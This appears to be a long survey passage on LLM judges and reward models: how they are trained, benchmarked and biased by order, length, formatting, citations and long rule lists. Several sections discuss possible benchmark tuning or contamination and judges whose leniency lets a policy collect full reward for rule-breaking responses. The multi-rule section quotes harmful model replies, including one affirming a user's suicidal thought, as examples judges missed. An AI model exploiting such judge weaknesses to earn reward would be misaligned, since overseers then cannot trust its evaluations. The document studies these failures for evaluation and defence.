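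They compared the result with a judge trained by a variant of GRPO on verdicts alone. Both started from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Written feedback gave higher accuracy on chat (80.5% against 74.1%), factuality (79.2% against 71.8%) and whether an answer stays on topic (85.7% against 80.0%). The verdict-trained judge scored 3 points higher on math and 4 points higher on safety in RewardBench 2.

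Those are useful gains on the kind of request where J1 improved least, but the overall advantage depends on ignoring 70% of the words. That setting averaged 82.5 across both benchmarks, compared with 80.3 for verdict rewards and 80.2 for feedback on every word. Ignoring 30% of the words gave only 80.6, and ignoring 50% gave 80.7.

After removing ties, multilingual examples and duplicates from HelpSteer3, Hong and colleagues found that about 918 of the 1,553 validation examples were exact copies of training examples. This probably inflates HelpSteer3 validation scores for judges trained on the uncleaned dataset.

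### Training the rubric writer and the judge together

Another way to teach a judge which criteria matter is to train a separate model to write them. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (May 2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, do this with two copies of Qwen3-8B. One reads the instruction and writes a rubric, and the other scores each response against it. A short warm-up uses labels from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and after that training needs only preference pairs. It alternates between two phases:

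1. The rubric writer stays fixed while the judge learns. The judge scores both responses several times. Each score for the better response earns a reward if it beats the average score of the worse one, and each score for the worse response earns a reward if it falls below the average of the better one.
2. The judge stays fixed while the rubric writer learns. The writer produces several rubrics, and each earns a reward if the judge ranks the better response higher when using it. Long or repetitive rubrics lose some of the reward.

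Comparing with an average reduces the effect of random variation. Suppose the true difference between two responses is Δ, each score has random error with standard deviation σ, and the judge scores each response n times. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that a comparison comes out right is:

J_n = Φ(Δ / (σ√(1 + 1/n)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If Δ equals σ, the chance is 76% with one score per response and 82% with five, and it can't go above 84% however many scores there are.

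Rubrics often produce ties, because two responses can meet the same criteria. To resolve these ties, Jiang and colleagues use the judge's probability of answering "true" to each criterion, minus its probability of answering "false". On InfoBench, an instruction-following test, this correctly resolved 98 of 140 ties, compared with 63 for random tie-breaking. On IFBench, a similar test, it correctly resolved 68 of 115, almost the same as the 67 for random tie-breaking.

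Qwen3-8B averaged 57.3 across ten tests when it was only prompted to write and apply rubrics, 69.3 after the warm-up, and 73.1 after reinforcement learning. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from the warm-up, in which the model learned to imitate existing rubrics and GPT-5-mini's labels. Reinforcement learning helped most on hard chat, where it raised the score from 71.0 to 79.2.

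The rubric writer's reward still depends on the final ranking, so a rubric that picks the better response for a bad reason gets the same reward as a good one. This problem is limited because the writer never sees the responses, so it can't tailor the criteria to a particular winner. A person can also read the rubric and spot a poor criterion.

### A test in medicine

*Beyond Correctness* (De Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues, August 2026) applied J1's recipe to medical tasks, using about 27,000 synthetic pairs. A program altered answers in controlled ways, and a formula scored each version against a known answer to determine which was better. Some pairs contained lists of a clinical trial's key elements, such as its patients and treatments. Others contained clinical calculations or answers to multiple-choice questions.

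The experiments compared three ways of training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and one followed by the other. The supervised fine-tuning used about 48,000 judgments written by Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, and the average is over five datasets.

| Judge | Trial elements | Calculations | Multiple choice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
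| No training | 84 | 65 | 76 | 75 |
| Fine-tuning | 88 | 71 | 79 | 79 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78 | 57 | 69 | 69 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 94 | 75 | 78 | 81 |
| GPT-5, no judge training | 94 | 80 | 91 | 89 |

Reinforcement learning alone made the judge worse than it was before training. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that a medical judge needs some knowledge of the domain first. That could explain why the judge didn't improve, but it doesn't easily explain why it lost 6 points on the same kinds of pairs it trained on. J1-8B started from the same Llama model, also without fine-tuning, and improved on all six of its tests. A problem with the training setup seems at least as likely, especially since de Oliveira and colleagues left out the Qwen models they tried because many outputs didn't follow the required format.

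They also tested the judges' reliability by having each one assess every pair three times. The share of pairs judged correctly at least once exceeded the share judged correctly all three times by 8 percentage points for the untrained model, 5 after both kinds of training, and 1 for GPT-5. Nearly all the errors were misjudgments rather than verdicts that a program couldn't read, which made up 2.3% of the untrained model's errors, 3.6% after reinforcement learning alone, and 1.6% after both kinds of training. For trial elements and calculations, the best small judge was right on 90% of pairs that were far apart in quality but only 69% of close ones.

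The labels are easy to verify, but they may not reflect what matters to a doctor. In one printed pair, both lists of trial elements match the reference poorly, with scores of 0.26 and 0.21 out of 1. The scores differ only because one list says "Turbuhaler", the name of an inhaler, and the other says "Turbuhaler device".

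## What judge benchmarks measure and how far to trust the scores

A judge benchmark is a set of responses with labels, and a judge's score is the share of labels it matches. The score's meaning therefore depends on how the labels were made.

### What the main test sets contain

The main test sets get their labels in quite different ways. The last column gives the average score of a judge that guesses.

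| Test set | What the judge does | Where the labels come from | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Picks the better response in 2,985 pairs | Earlier human preferences, manual checks, unit tests, marked math solutions | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | Picks the one good response out of four, for 1,865 prompts | Model judges, programs, majority votes, manual checks | 25% |
| JudgeBench | Picks the correct response in 350 pairs | Answer keys and unit tests | 25% in both orders, 50% in one |
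| RM-Bench | Picks the correct response despite differences in style, for 1,327 prompts | Inserted errors, answer keys, unit tests, human checks | 50% |
| PPE Preference | Predicts a person's choice in 16,038 pairs | Votes by Chatbot Arena users | 50% |
| PPE Correctness | Picks correct responses to 2,555 prompts, with 32 responses each | Answer keys and other programs | 50% on pairs |
| LLM-AggreFact | Decides whether a document supports a claim | Human annotators | 50% |
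| ProcessBench | Finds the first wrong step in a math solution, if there is one | Human experts | Depends on the number of steps |

*RewardBench* (2024) is the oldest of the general-purpose sets, and most of its pairs come from earlier datasets. Later benchmarks were meant to have pairs that are harder or closer to real use.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from hard questions with known answers, such as those from college exams and programming contests. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a right response with a wrong one for each. Because the same model wrote both, a judge gets little help from differences in style.

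JudgeBench is based on the reasoning that a model that can't answer a question reliably will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-4o judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly with the answers shown in either order, and solved 54.6% of the same questions itself. The two rates differed more within subjects. GPT-4o judged math better than it solved it (75.0% against 58.9%), but judged code worse than it wrote it (59.5% against 73.8%). A JudgeBench score mostly measures problem-solving and has little to do with whether a judge can pick the better of two poems.

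*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether style can outweigh content. In one example, the right response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces only the word "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model gave the right response 4.48 points and the wrong one 4.47, but it gave a longer version of the wrong response 4.66.

RM-Bench has a right and a wrong response to each prompt, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison counts as easy if the right response has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong response has the more elaborate style. In 2024, leading reward models averaged 46.6% accuracy on the hard comparisons, below the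 50% expected from guessing.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They objected to pairs made by deliberately damaging a good response, as in RM-Bench's chat category, because the resulting errors may not look like the ones models actually make. Half of PPE is votes by 6,120 people on responses from 20 models. For the other half, four models answered checkable questions 32 times each, and a program marked every response.

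*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, uses mostly previously unreleased messages from chatbot users as prompts. It also adds questions with many right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A good judge scores every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring red to green.

Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, but the new format may explain much of the drop. To pick the best of four responses, a judge has to get three comparisons right. If it is right on 93% of pairs and its errors are independent, it succeeds 80% of the time (0.93³).

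### Current standings

A score near 88 on RewardBench was strong in 2024, but judges have since passed it. EvalPlanner reached 93.9 in January 2025. The table compares strong results from 2024 with more recent ones, including two from *Skill-RM* (2026) and *Patterning in Practice* (2026). *Skill-RM* describes a grading method built on Alibaba's Qwen models, and *Patterning in Practice* reprints published RM-Bench scores.

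| Test set | 2024 | Since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 88.3 (Self-Taught Evaluator) | 94.0 (Skywork-Reward-V2, tested September 2026) |
| RewardBench 2 | Not yet released | 85.0 (Skill-RM, June 2026) |
| JudgeBench | 75.4 (OpenAI's o1-preview, both orders) | 93.1 (GPT-6 Astra, one order, September 2026) |
| RM-Bench | 70.1 (Skywork-Reward) | 96.0 (Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on 40 million pairs) |
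| PPE Preference | 68.6 (several judges combined) | 68.3 (DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, 2025) |
| PPE Correctness | 69 (Athene-RM-70B) | 87.0 (GPT-5, 2025) |

These figures come from papers with different prompts and rules, so small gaps between them mean little. The strictest comparison on JudgeBench is between o1-preview's 75.4 and GPT-5's 84.9 in 2025, because both models had to choose the correct response in both orders of presentation. GPT-5 also scored 84.6 on ProcessBench that year. On LLM-AggreFact, FLAMe's 81.1 from 2024 is too old to represent current performance.

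Scores rose by more than 17 points on JudgeBench, RM-Bench and PPE Correctness, where one response is supposed to be objectively better, but did not rise on PPE Preference, where the labels are people's votes. Part of the JudgeBench gain probably comes from scoring each pair of responses in only one order.

### Wrong labels

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, and a judge is right on 95% of pairs. If the two kinds of error are independent, the judge matches the label when both are right (0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%), so it scores 90.5%. A perfect judge scores 95%, and any judge that scores higher must be agreeing with some of the wrong labels.

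Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, estimated how many labels are wrong by looking at how 114 models answered each question. On a sound question, stronger models match the label more often than weaker ones. If stronger models match it less often, the label is probably wrong. They described each question with a curve that psychologists use to analyze exams:

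P(match) = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is a model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, so the chance of matching the label moves from c for very weak models toward d for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted the curve once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged the question if d = 0 gave the better fit.

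They flagged 874 of about 21,000 questions. GPT-5.4 then reviewed the labels, using other strong models' opinions, and judged that 81% of the flagged questions had a wrong label or no single right answer, compared with 3% of the others. This check isn't independent, because strong models were used for both the flagging and the review. Still, some errors are obvious. In a RewardBench question about business etiquette in Japan, the response labeled as better says women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

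The flagged questions make up about 3% of RewardBench, 6% of RM-Bench, 8% of JudgeBench and 10% of RewardBench 2. RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons have the highest share, at 32%. In these, the supposedly better response is short, and the other is detailed but contains an inserted error. A reasonable judge might prefer the detailed one if the error is minor.

These rates matter most for the top scores. If four fifths of the flagged JudgeBench labels really are bad, a perfect judge would score about 93%, the same as GPT-6 Astra. JudgeBench can't show whether, or how much, GPT-6 Astra could still improve on questions like these.

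By a similar estimate, a perfect judge would score around 90% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, averaged over its four subjects. The Skywork model trained on 40 million pairs scored 93.5, which looks too high. Land and Bikel found that a model from the same series matched 78% of the flagged labels, while the other reward models matched 38%. Either benchmark questions got into that model's training data or its developers tuned it to the benchmarks, directly or through data modeled on them. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which, because Skywork hasn't released the training data for that series.

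### Saturation and tuning to the test

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Parts of RewardBench reached this point within months. Tan and colleagues reported that the best reward models scored up to 97% on its math and code pairs in 2024, and suspected that the models had trained on the same data. Even without label errors, chance can move a score near 94% on 2,985 pairs by about 0.9 points either way, so a new judge that beats the record by half a point may not be any better.

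Developers can also inflate a score by choosing which version of a judge to release. Meta's researchers selected their *J1* models by accuracy on RewardBench, then reported 93.3 for the larger one on the same benchmark. If they had picked the best of ten equally good versions whose errors were unrelated, luck would have added about 0.7 points. Versions from one training run make many of the same errors, so the real effect was probably smaller. J1 also improved on test sets not used for selection. Selecting on JudgeBench would be riskier, because it has only 350 pairs and luck could add about 4 points.

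Malik and colleagues found signs of broader tuning when they compared scores on the two versions of RewardBench. The scores correlated more closely for reward models they had trained themselves than for other developers' models. Some of those developers had probably built their models with the first version in mind, so the models lost part of their advantage on new questions.

### Responses from older models

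GPT-4o wrote all of JudgeBench's responses and nearly all of RM-Bench's, and voters in PPE compared models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3. A judge in late 2026 has to grade much stronger models. Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, so a high score on GPT-4o's mistakes may not predict how well a judge grades newer models.

A judge's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the responses. Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, and Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed, at 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's. Part of Claude's drop comes from how the questions were selected, since each set keeps only those that the model writing the responses sometimes gets wrong. But a developer who uses a model to judge its own outputs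 also needs it to judge answers to questions it sometimes gets wrong.

Updating PPE is a partial remedy. Frick and colleagues can collect new votes on current models at any time, and anyone can add another benchmark with checkable answers. But the new scores are then hard to compare with the old ones, because the pairs have changed.

### Human disagreement as a ceiling

If people disagree about which response is better, no judge can match every vote. On MT-Bench, voters agreed with each other 81% of the time, excluding ties, but a judge may be able to agree with voters more often than that.

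If each voter independently picks the more popular response with probability q, two voters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². A judge that always picks the more popular response matches a single vote with probability q. If two voters agree 81% of the time, q is about 0.89, so a judge can match at most about 89% of individual votes.

That calculation treats every question as equally divisive. People might instead be unanimous on 62% of questions and evenly split on the rest. They would still agree 81% of the time, but no judge could match more than 81% of votes. The highest possible score on MT-Bench is therefore between 81% and 89%, and GPT-4's 85% in 2023 was already in that range.

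PPE Preference doesn't provide an agreement rate among voters, so nobody can calculate its ceiling this way. The flat scores suggest that models are close to it. In the *J1* results, DeepSeek-R1 beat Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by 20 points on JudgeBench but only 2 points on PPE Preference. Another possible explanation is that models have become better at reasoning without learning anything new about what people like.

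In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven people to compare 23 pairs of responses, nearly all chosen because language-model judges had disagreed on them. The people agreed on the better response only 62% of the time, but they agreed 92% of the time on single qualities, such as which response was more specific. They mostly saw the same differences but weighed them differently.

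Across 50,013 pairs, 21 language-model judges also agreed more often on single qualities (88%) than on the winner (74%). A judge can therefore score badly on a benchmark just because it weights qualities differently from the benchmark's labels. To test this, Cao and colleagues kept each judge's assessments of 87 qualities and adjusted only the weight of each quality to fit a dataset's labels. Average agreement with the labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. The best-fitting weights depended on the dataset. For example, wordier responses tended to win in Nectar, a collection of preferences, but lose in the correctness half of PPE.

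On the RM-Bench pairs, several judges matched the labels almost perfectly after this adjustment. Cao and colleagues attribute this to clear differences in style that make the labels easy to predict. So even a benchmark designed to reward substance over style can have a pattern that a judge could learn from its labels.

Judges can score well below people even when people agree on the better response. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* tests judges on text and images, using pairs of responses on which human experts strongly agree. People score above 90% on it, while top judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score between 66% and 75%.

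### Fine-tuned judges outside their training format

A judge can do well on pairs like those it trained on and badly on others. The largest JudgeLM model beat GPT-4 on the PandaLM test set but scored only 35.7% on JudgeBench. On JudgeBench, the smallest JudgeLM model scored 25.1%, the same as guessing, and PandaLM's judge scored 13.1%.

Tan and colleagues describe nearly all the fine-tuned judges they tested as worse than chance because they compare the scores with 50%, which is the right baseline only for a judge whose verdict never depends on the order of the responses. Most of these judges scored somewhat above the 25% expected from independent guesses. Skywork's two judges, which were newer, beat the Llama models they started from by 5 points at 70 billion parameters and 12 points at 8 billion. Fine-tuning can therefore help on unfamiliar questions, but the early judges started from weak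 models and had easy training data.

Some of the Self-Taught Evaluator's biggest gain, 25 points on RewardBench's hard chat category, probably came from training on pairs like those in the test. In each training pair, the rejected answer responds to a slightly different instruction. Part of the hard chat category comes from LLMBar, a test set that uses the same method, and RewardBench 2 adopted it for its "focus" category.

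More recent judges have the same problem. RM-R1 is a family of judges trained to reason before giving a verdict. One 32-billion-parameter version scored 83.9 on RM-Bench, according to *Skill-RM*, but only 48.0% on a test of shopping assistants in *E-GenRM* (2026), where another version of the same size scored 28.7%.

The shopping test has 373 expert-labeled decisions, and a judge must choose correctly with the two responses in both orders, so guessing scores 25%. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 74.8%, but it had an advantage because a model that scores each response separately can't be inconsistent about order and would get 50% by guessing. The test also marks a verdict wrong if a program can't read it, so formatting problems may explain part of RM-R1's poor result. A developer who used RM-R1 without modification would have the same problems, though.

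*RM-OPD* (2026) compares three existing 7-billion-parameter judges with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model with no judge training. All three judges had higher average scores than Qwen across 16 tests, by 2 to 5 points. But on the safety and coding pairs of one benchmark, RMB, two of them scored 74.3% and 71.1%, below Qwen's 77.7%. Judge training usually helps, but it can make a model worse at some tasks even when its average score rises.

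### Picking the best of several answers

Developers often use judges and reward models to choose the best of many answers to one question, which is harder than comparing two. The best of the three judges in *RM-OPD* was right on 78.9% of RMB's pairs, but only 65.4% of the time when it had to prefer the best answer to every alternative.

Malik and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. They had a small model, Tulu 3, write 16 answers to each question in seven test sets covering math, code, facts, reasoning and instructions, and 113 reward models each chose the best answer. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is strong evidence that the benchmark measures something useful, but the score is a much weaker guide to how well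 a policy performs after reinforcement learning.

The figure covers reward models of widely varying quality, so it shows that RewardBench 2 can separate good models from bad. It is less informative about two models near the top whose scores differ by a point. All the answers also came from one 8-billion-parameter model, and a reward model that detects that model's mistakes may miss those of a stronger model.

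Frick and colleagues tested how well reward models choose among answers as the number of answers grows. With more answers, at least one is more likely to be right, but one is also more likely to be wrong in a way that fools the reward model. On a set of programming problems, many reward models made worse choices once the number of answers passed a certain point. A score based on pairs of answers doesn't show this decline, so PPE measures how well the reward model chooses for every number of answers from 1 to 32.

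A benchmark's category scores can be more useful than its average. Malik and colleagues found that the math category in RewardBench 2 was an especially good guide to choosing answers in math and code, while the factuality category had the highest correlation overall. The focus category, which tests whether a model can spot off-topic answers, was a weaker guide. A developer who needs a reward model to choose between programs should therefore prefer one with a high math score to one whose average comes from its focus score.

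## Judge errors caused by order, length, style and long rule lists

A judge is biased when something unrelated to the quality of the responses changes its verdict. Researchers test for a bias by changing only one irrelevant feature, such as the order of the responses, and counting how many verdicts change.

A bias is different from an ordinary mistake. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, give the example of a response claiming that the square root of 36 is 7 because 7 times 7 is 36. A judge that accepts this claim has made an arithmetic mistake. A judge that rejects it as written but accepts it when "undoubtedly" is added in front has a bias toward confident wording.

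### Early tests of order and length

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether the order of answers affects a judge's verdict. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening MT-Bench question twice, then had three models judge each pair in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2%, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, on 23.8%. All three leaned toward the first answer. Claude-v1 favored it on 75% of pairs, partly because it was labeled "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2% and it leaned toward the second answer.

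This was a harsh test because two answers from the same model are often about equally good. A changed verdict on such a pair does less harm than one on a pair with a clear winner.

To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the new list in front of the old one. A five-item list therefore became a ten-item list that made every point twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in two.

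### Twelve biases in one benchmark

Zhou and colleagues' JudgeBiasBench, from March 2026, tests twelve biases on pairs from HelpSteer3, where people have marked the better response. For most of the biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites both responses, removing a feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one. In the authority test, the worse response might cite an invented book. Other tests leave the responses unchanged but swap their order or tell the judge that 90% of people prefer the worse one. The gender and race tests add an opening such as "I am a woman" to the better response.

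Rewriting can change which response is better, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the rewritten pairs and discarded any where it disagreed with the human label. Only 291 of the 500 length pairs remained. If length also biases Gemini 2.5 Pro, this check removed some of the pairs that best reveal the bias, and the benchmark overstates judges' accuracy.

The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

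BSR = (pairs judged correctly before the change but wrongly after it) / (pairs judged correctly before the change)

A judge that gets 400 of 500 pairs right, then gets 60 of those 400 wrong after the change, has a rate of 15%. The table gives the rates for five of the biases and an overall rate for all the biases that apply to each judge. The Skywork reward model scores each response separately, so the tests of order and majority opinion don't apply to it.

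| Judge | Length | Formatting | Citations | Majority opinion | Order | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 28.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 | 35.2 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 59.1 | 35.9 | 28.9 | 40.8 | 31.5 | 31.6 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 10.6 | 15.1 | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5 | 20.4 | 3.6 | – | – | 11.4 |
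| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 3.1 | 19.5 | 9.6 | 10.2 |

The stronger judges are fairly resistant to invented citations but more easily biased by length and formatting. The worst bias is length for o4-mini and formatting for Claude. Order still affects some capable models, such as Moonshot's Kimi-K2, which has an order-bias rate of 25.4%.

The race test also gave high rates, including 25.5% for o4-mini. These rates are harder to interpret because a judge might mark down an answer about decimals for any irrelevant opening, not only "I am black".

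The rate counts every verdict that changes from right to wrong, including those an unstable judge would change without any bias. Zhou and colleagues also report changes from wrong to right, which the bias can't explain because it favors the worse response. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, so its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the counts were 384 and 291, and accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. Claude's drop is too large to be chance, but much of its 10.2% rate is probably inconsistency rather than bias.

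A reward model can be accurate on ordinary pairs and still have a high bias sensitivity rate. A Llama-based reward model from the RewardBench 2 project was right on 83.1% of the unaltered pairs, almost the same as Skywork's 83.0%, but its bias sensitivity rate was 23.3%, about twice Skywork's.

### Formatting and citations in newer judges

Order bias has become a smaller problem as models have improved. Soumik tested five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Judging the Judges* (2026). On a scale where 0 means no bias, order bias was at most 0.04. Style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favor of text with headings and bullet points over plain prose.

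The direction of length bias varies by model. When one response was a padded version of the other, Llama and two Gemini models favored the padded one, with scores from 0.24 to 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). Soumik also included pairs in which the longer response was better because the shorter one had been cut off. Every judge chose the longer one at least 88% of the time. This second test matters because a judge that always chose the shorter response would pass the first.

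Citations can still sway a recent model. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gave judges two answers with the same content, only one of which displayed citations. On HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the Claude model and 47.2% for the DeepSeek model. Naming a source had one of the strongest effects, so extra length wasn't the main cause. The judges usually explained their choices by describing the cited answer as better supported or easier to verify.

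It is reasonable for a judge to favor answers with references if the sources are real and the judge has checked them. However, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as models. Training a judge on human preferences could therefore teach it these biases.

### Swapping the order and warning the judge

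Running the judge in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie requires twice as many judge calls. Randomizing the order requires only one call per comparison and makes position bias roughly cancel out over many comparisons, although individual verdicts can still be wrong. Neither method corrects for length or formatting bias, because changing the order of the responses doesn't change their length or formatting.

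Swapping can also lower accuracy. On LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges, accuracy fell by 11.1 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7.5 for Gemini Pro and 6.5 for Llama. This is probably because every pair in LLMBar has a winner, so a tie counts as a mistake and the judge gets credit only for pairs it judges correctly in both orders. The second run helps little when a judge has almost no order bias.

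Another option is to include examples in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% by first showing it three good judgments, but the longer prompts cost four times as much. They also warned that a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

*Judging the Judges* compared nine strategies, and the largest gains in agreement were 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a low-cost combination of fixes, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% agreement at about $0.001 per judgment, while Claude reached 69.5% at about $0.015. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro could be due to chance, so a fix that works for one judge may not help another.

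A developer can also warn the judge about a particular bias before it reads the responses. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) calls this bias-aware prompting, and tests judges with wrong answers that cite fabricated studies, sound certain, or are formatted with equations and step headings. Without a warning, GPT-5.5 chose the worse of two answers 50.5% of the time when that answer cited fabricated studies. Prompts telling it to disregard citations reduced this to 0%. However, the developer has to know which bias to warn about, and the warning can overcorrect, because a judge that ignores all citations can't reward an answer for having good ones.

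### Training on altered pairs

A more lasting approach is to train the judge on pairs designed to trigger its biases. J1 did this only for order, through its consistency reward. Zhou and colleagues did it for all twelve biases, using GPT-4o to write wrong answers that were long, confident or well formatted. GPT-4o then checked whether each answer was worse than the original good one, and the researchers discarded the 11.9% of examples that failed. A second model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, agreed with GPT-4o's checks on 83.7% of examples, so about one in six was open to dispute.

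They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a small number of GPT-4o's judgments and then applied GRPO, rewarding each correct verdict. The table compares this with the same training on ordinary pairs. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns require a correct verdict in both orders.

| Training | Bias sensitivity | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
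|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9 | 71.8 | 61.4 | 37.1 | 45.8 |
| Ordinary pairs | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 53.4 | 61.8 |
| Altered pairs added | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 49.7 | 59.3 |

The altered pairs halved the bias sensitivity rate but lowered scores on the general benchmarks by a few points. Zhou and colleagues consider this tradeoff worthwhile, and it may be for a small judge.

But the trained judge did better on the altered pairs than on the originals, whereas a judge that had only learned to ignore formatting should do about equally well on both. In the training data and in most of the tests, the tempting feature always belongs to the worse response, so the judge could have learned to penalize that feature. Two reward models trained on altered pairs showed the same pattern. One scored 77.2% on the original pairs and 83.7% on the altered ones.

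Pairs in which the better response is also longer or better formatted would settle the question, as Soumik's cut-off responses do for length, but JudgeBiasBench's length and formatting tests include no such pairs. The training also covered the same twelve biases as the benchmark, so the result doesn't show whether a judge would resist a bias it wasn't trained on.

### FairJudge's three stages

*FairJudge*, from February 2026, also tries to train biases away, and adds the goal of making pairwise and pointwise verdicts agree. In one of its examples, DeepSeek-V3 scored two rewrites of a sentence 6 and 8 when grading them separately, but called them a tie when comparing them directly.

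The judge's training has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to apply a written rubric. DPO then trains it to prefer judgments that stay the same when order, length or formatting changes. Finally, GRPO rewards it for pairwise verdicts that agree with the recorded scores of the two responses, and for short verdicts that match the ones it reaches with full reasoning.

The 8-billion-parameter judge's pairwise and pointwise verdicts agreed 65.52% of the time, up from 60.59% for the model it started from, but they still conflicted in more than a third of cases. On the human-labeled PandaLM test, agreement rose from 69.63% to 76.83%, and it was still 75.70% without the DPO stage.

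Those results are better evidence that the training works as a whole than that it removes bias. *FairJudge* does not report how often verdicts change with order, length or formatting before and after training. Its test set for pairwise and pointwise agreement also comes from the same process as its training data, so the improvement could be smaller on other data.

### One rule alone and the same rule in a list

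Judges can also contradict themselves about the same responses when only the amount of instruction changes. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, November 2026) describes this problem in judges that check whether a response breaks any of a set of rules. The researchers work at Princeton's Polaris Lab and MATS, a research training program.

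In the study's main example, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The response calls it generally safe, doesn't suggest seeing a doctor, and says to try it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 checked this response against one rule, which forbids giving regulated advice, and found a violation. The rule comes from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. Haiku then checked the same response against 57 Model Spec rules, including that one, and found no violations. It mentioned "maybe a minor concern about missing a safety disclaimer" in its reasoning but didn't pursue it.

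A judge contradicts itself if it finds that a response breaks a rule when checking that rule alone, but finds no violation when checking the full list. It can also do the reverse, finding a violation in the full list but none when it checks each rule separately. Liao and colleagues found that when the verdicts conflicted, the judge was almost always more lenient with the full list, and that every model they tested became less consistent as the list grew.

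Inconsistency alone doesn't show which verdict is wrong. Suppose a judge checks each rule separately and wrongly flags an acceptable response 1% of the time per rule. If the errors are independent, checking 57 rules will produce at least one false alarm for about 44% of acceptable responses (1 − 0.99^57). Some of the increase in inconsistency with longer lists could therefore come from single-rule checks that are too strict.

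The printed examples suggest that the lenient verdicts are often wrong. In one, a user asks whether their family would be better off if they died, and the response says yes. When Olmo-3-32B, an open model, checked only the rule against encouraging self-harm, it marked the response as a violation. When given all 57 rules, it judged that the response was "being cautious". GPT-OSS-120B similarly cleared a response that told a tipsy user to drive in place of a drunker driver, because it judged that this encouraged safe behavior.

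This is a serious problem for a developer who grades responses against a long specification, because giving the judge the whole document at once is the cheapest method. The judge then misses violations it would catch if it checked one rule at a time. If its verdicts also serve as rewards, the policy gets full reward for responses that break rules. Liao and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the problem, since developers typically reward models for following one rule at a time and then expect them to follow the whole set.

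Prompting the judge to reason in a structured way did not reliably help. Checking each rule separately avoids the problem, but it multiplies the cost, and false alarms would still add up across the checks. At the prices Li and colleagues measured for pairwise judgments, 57 checks would cost about 68 cents per response with GPT-6 and a quarter of a cent with Jev.

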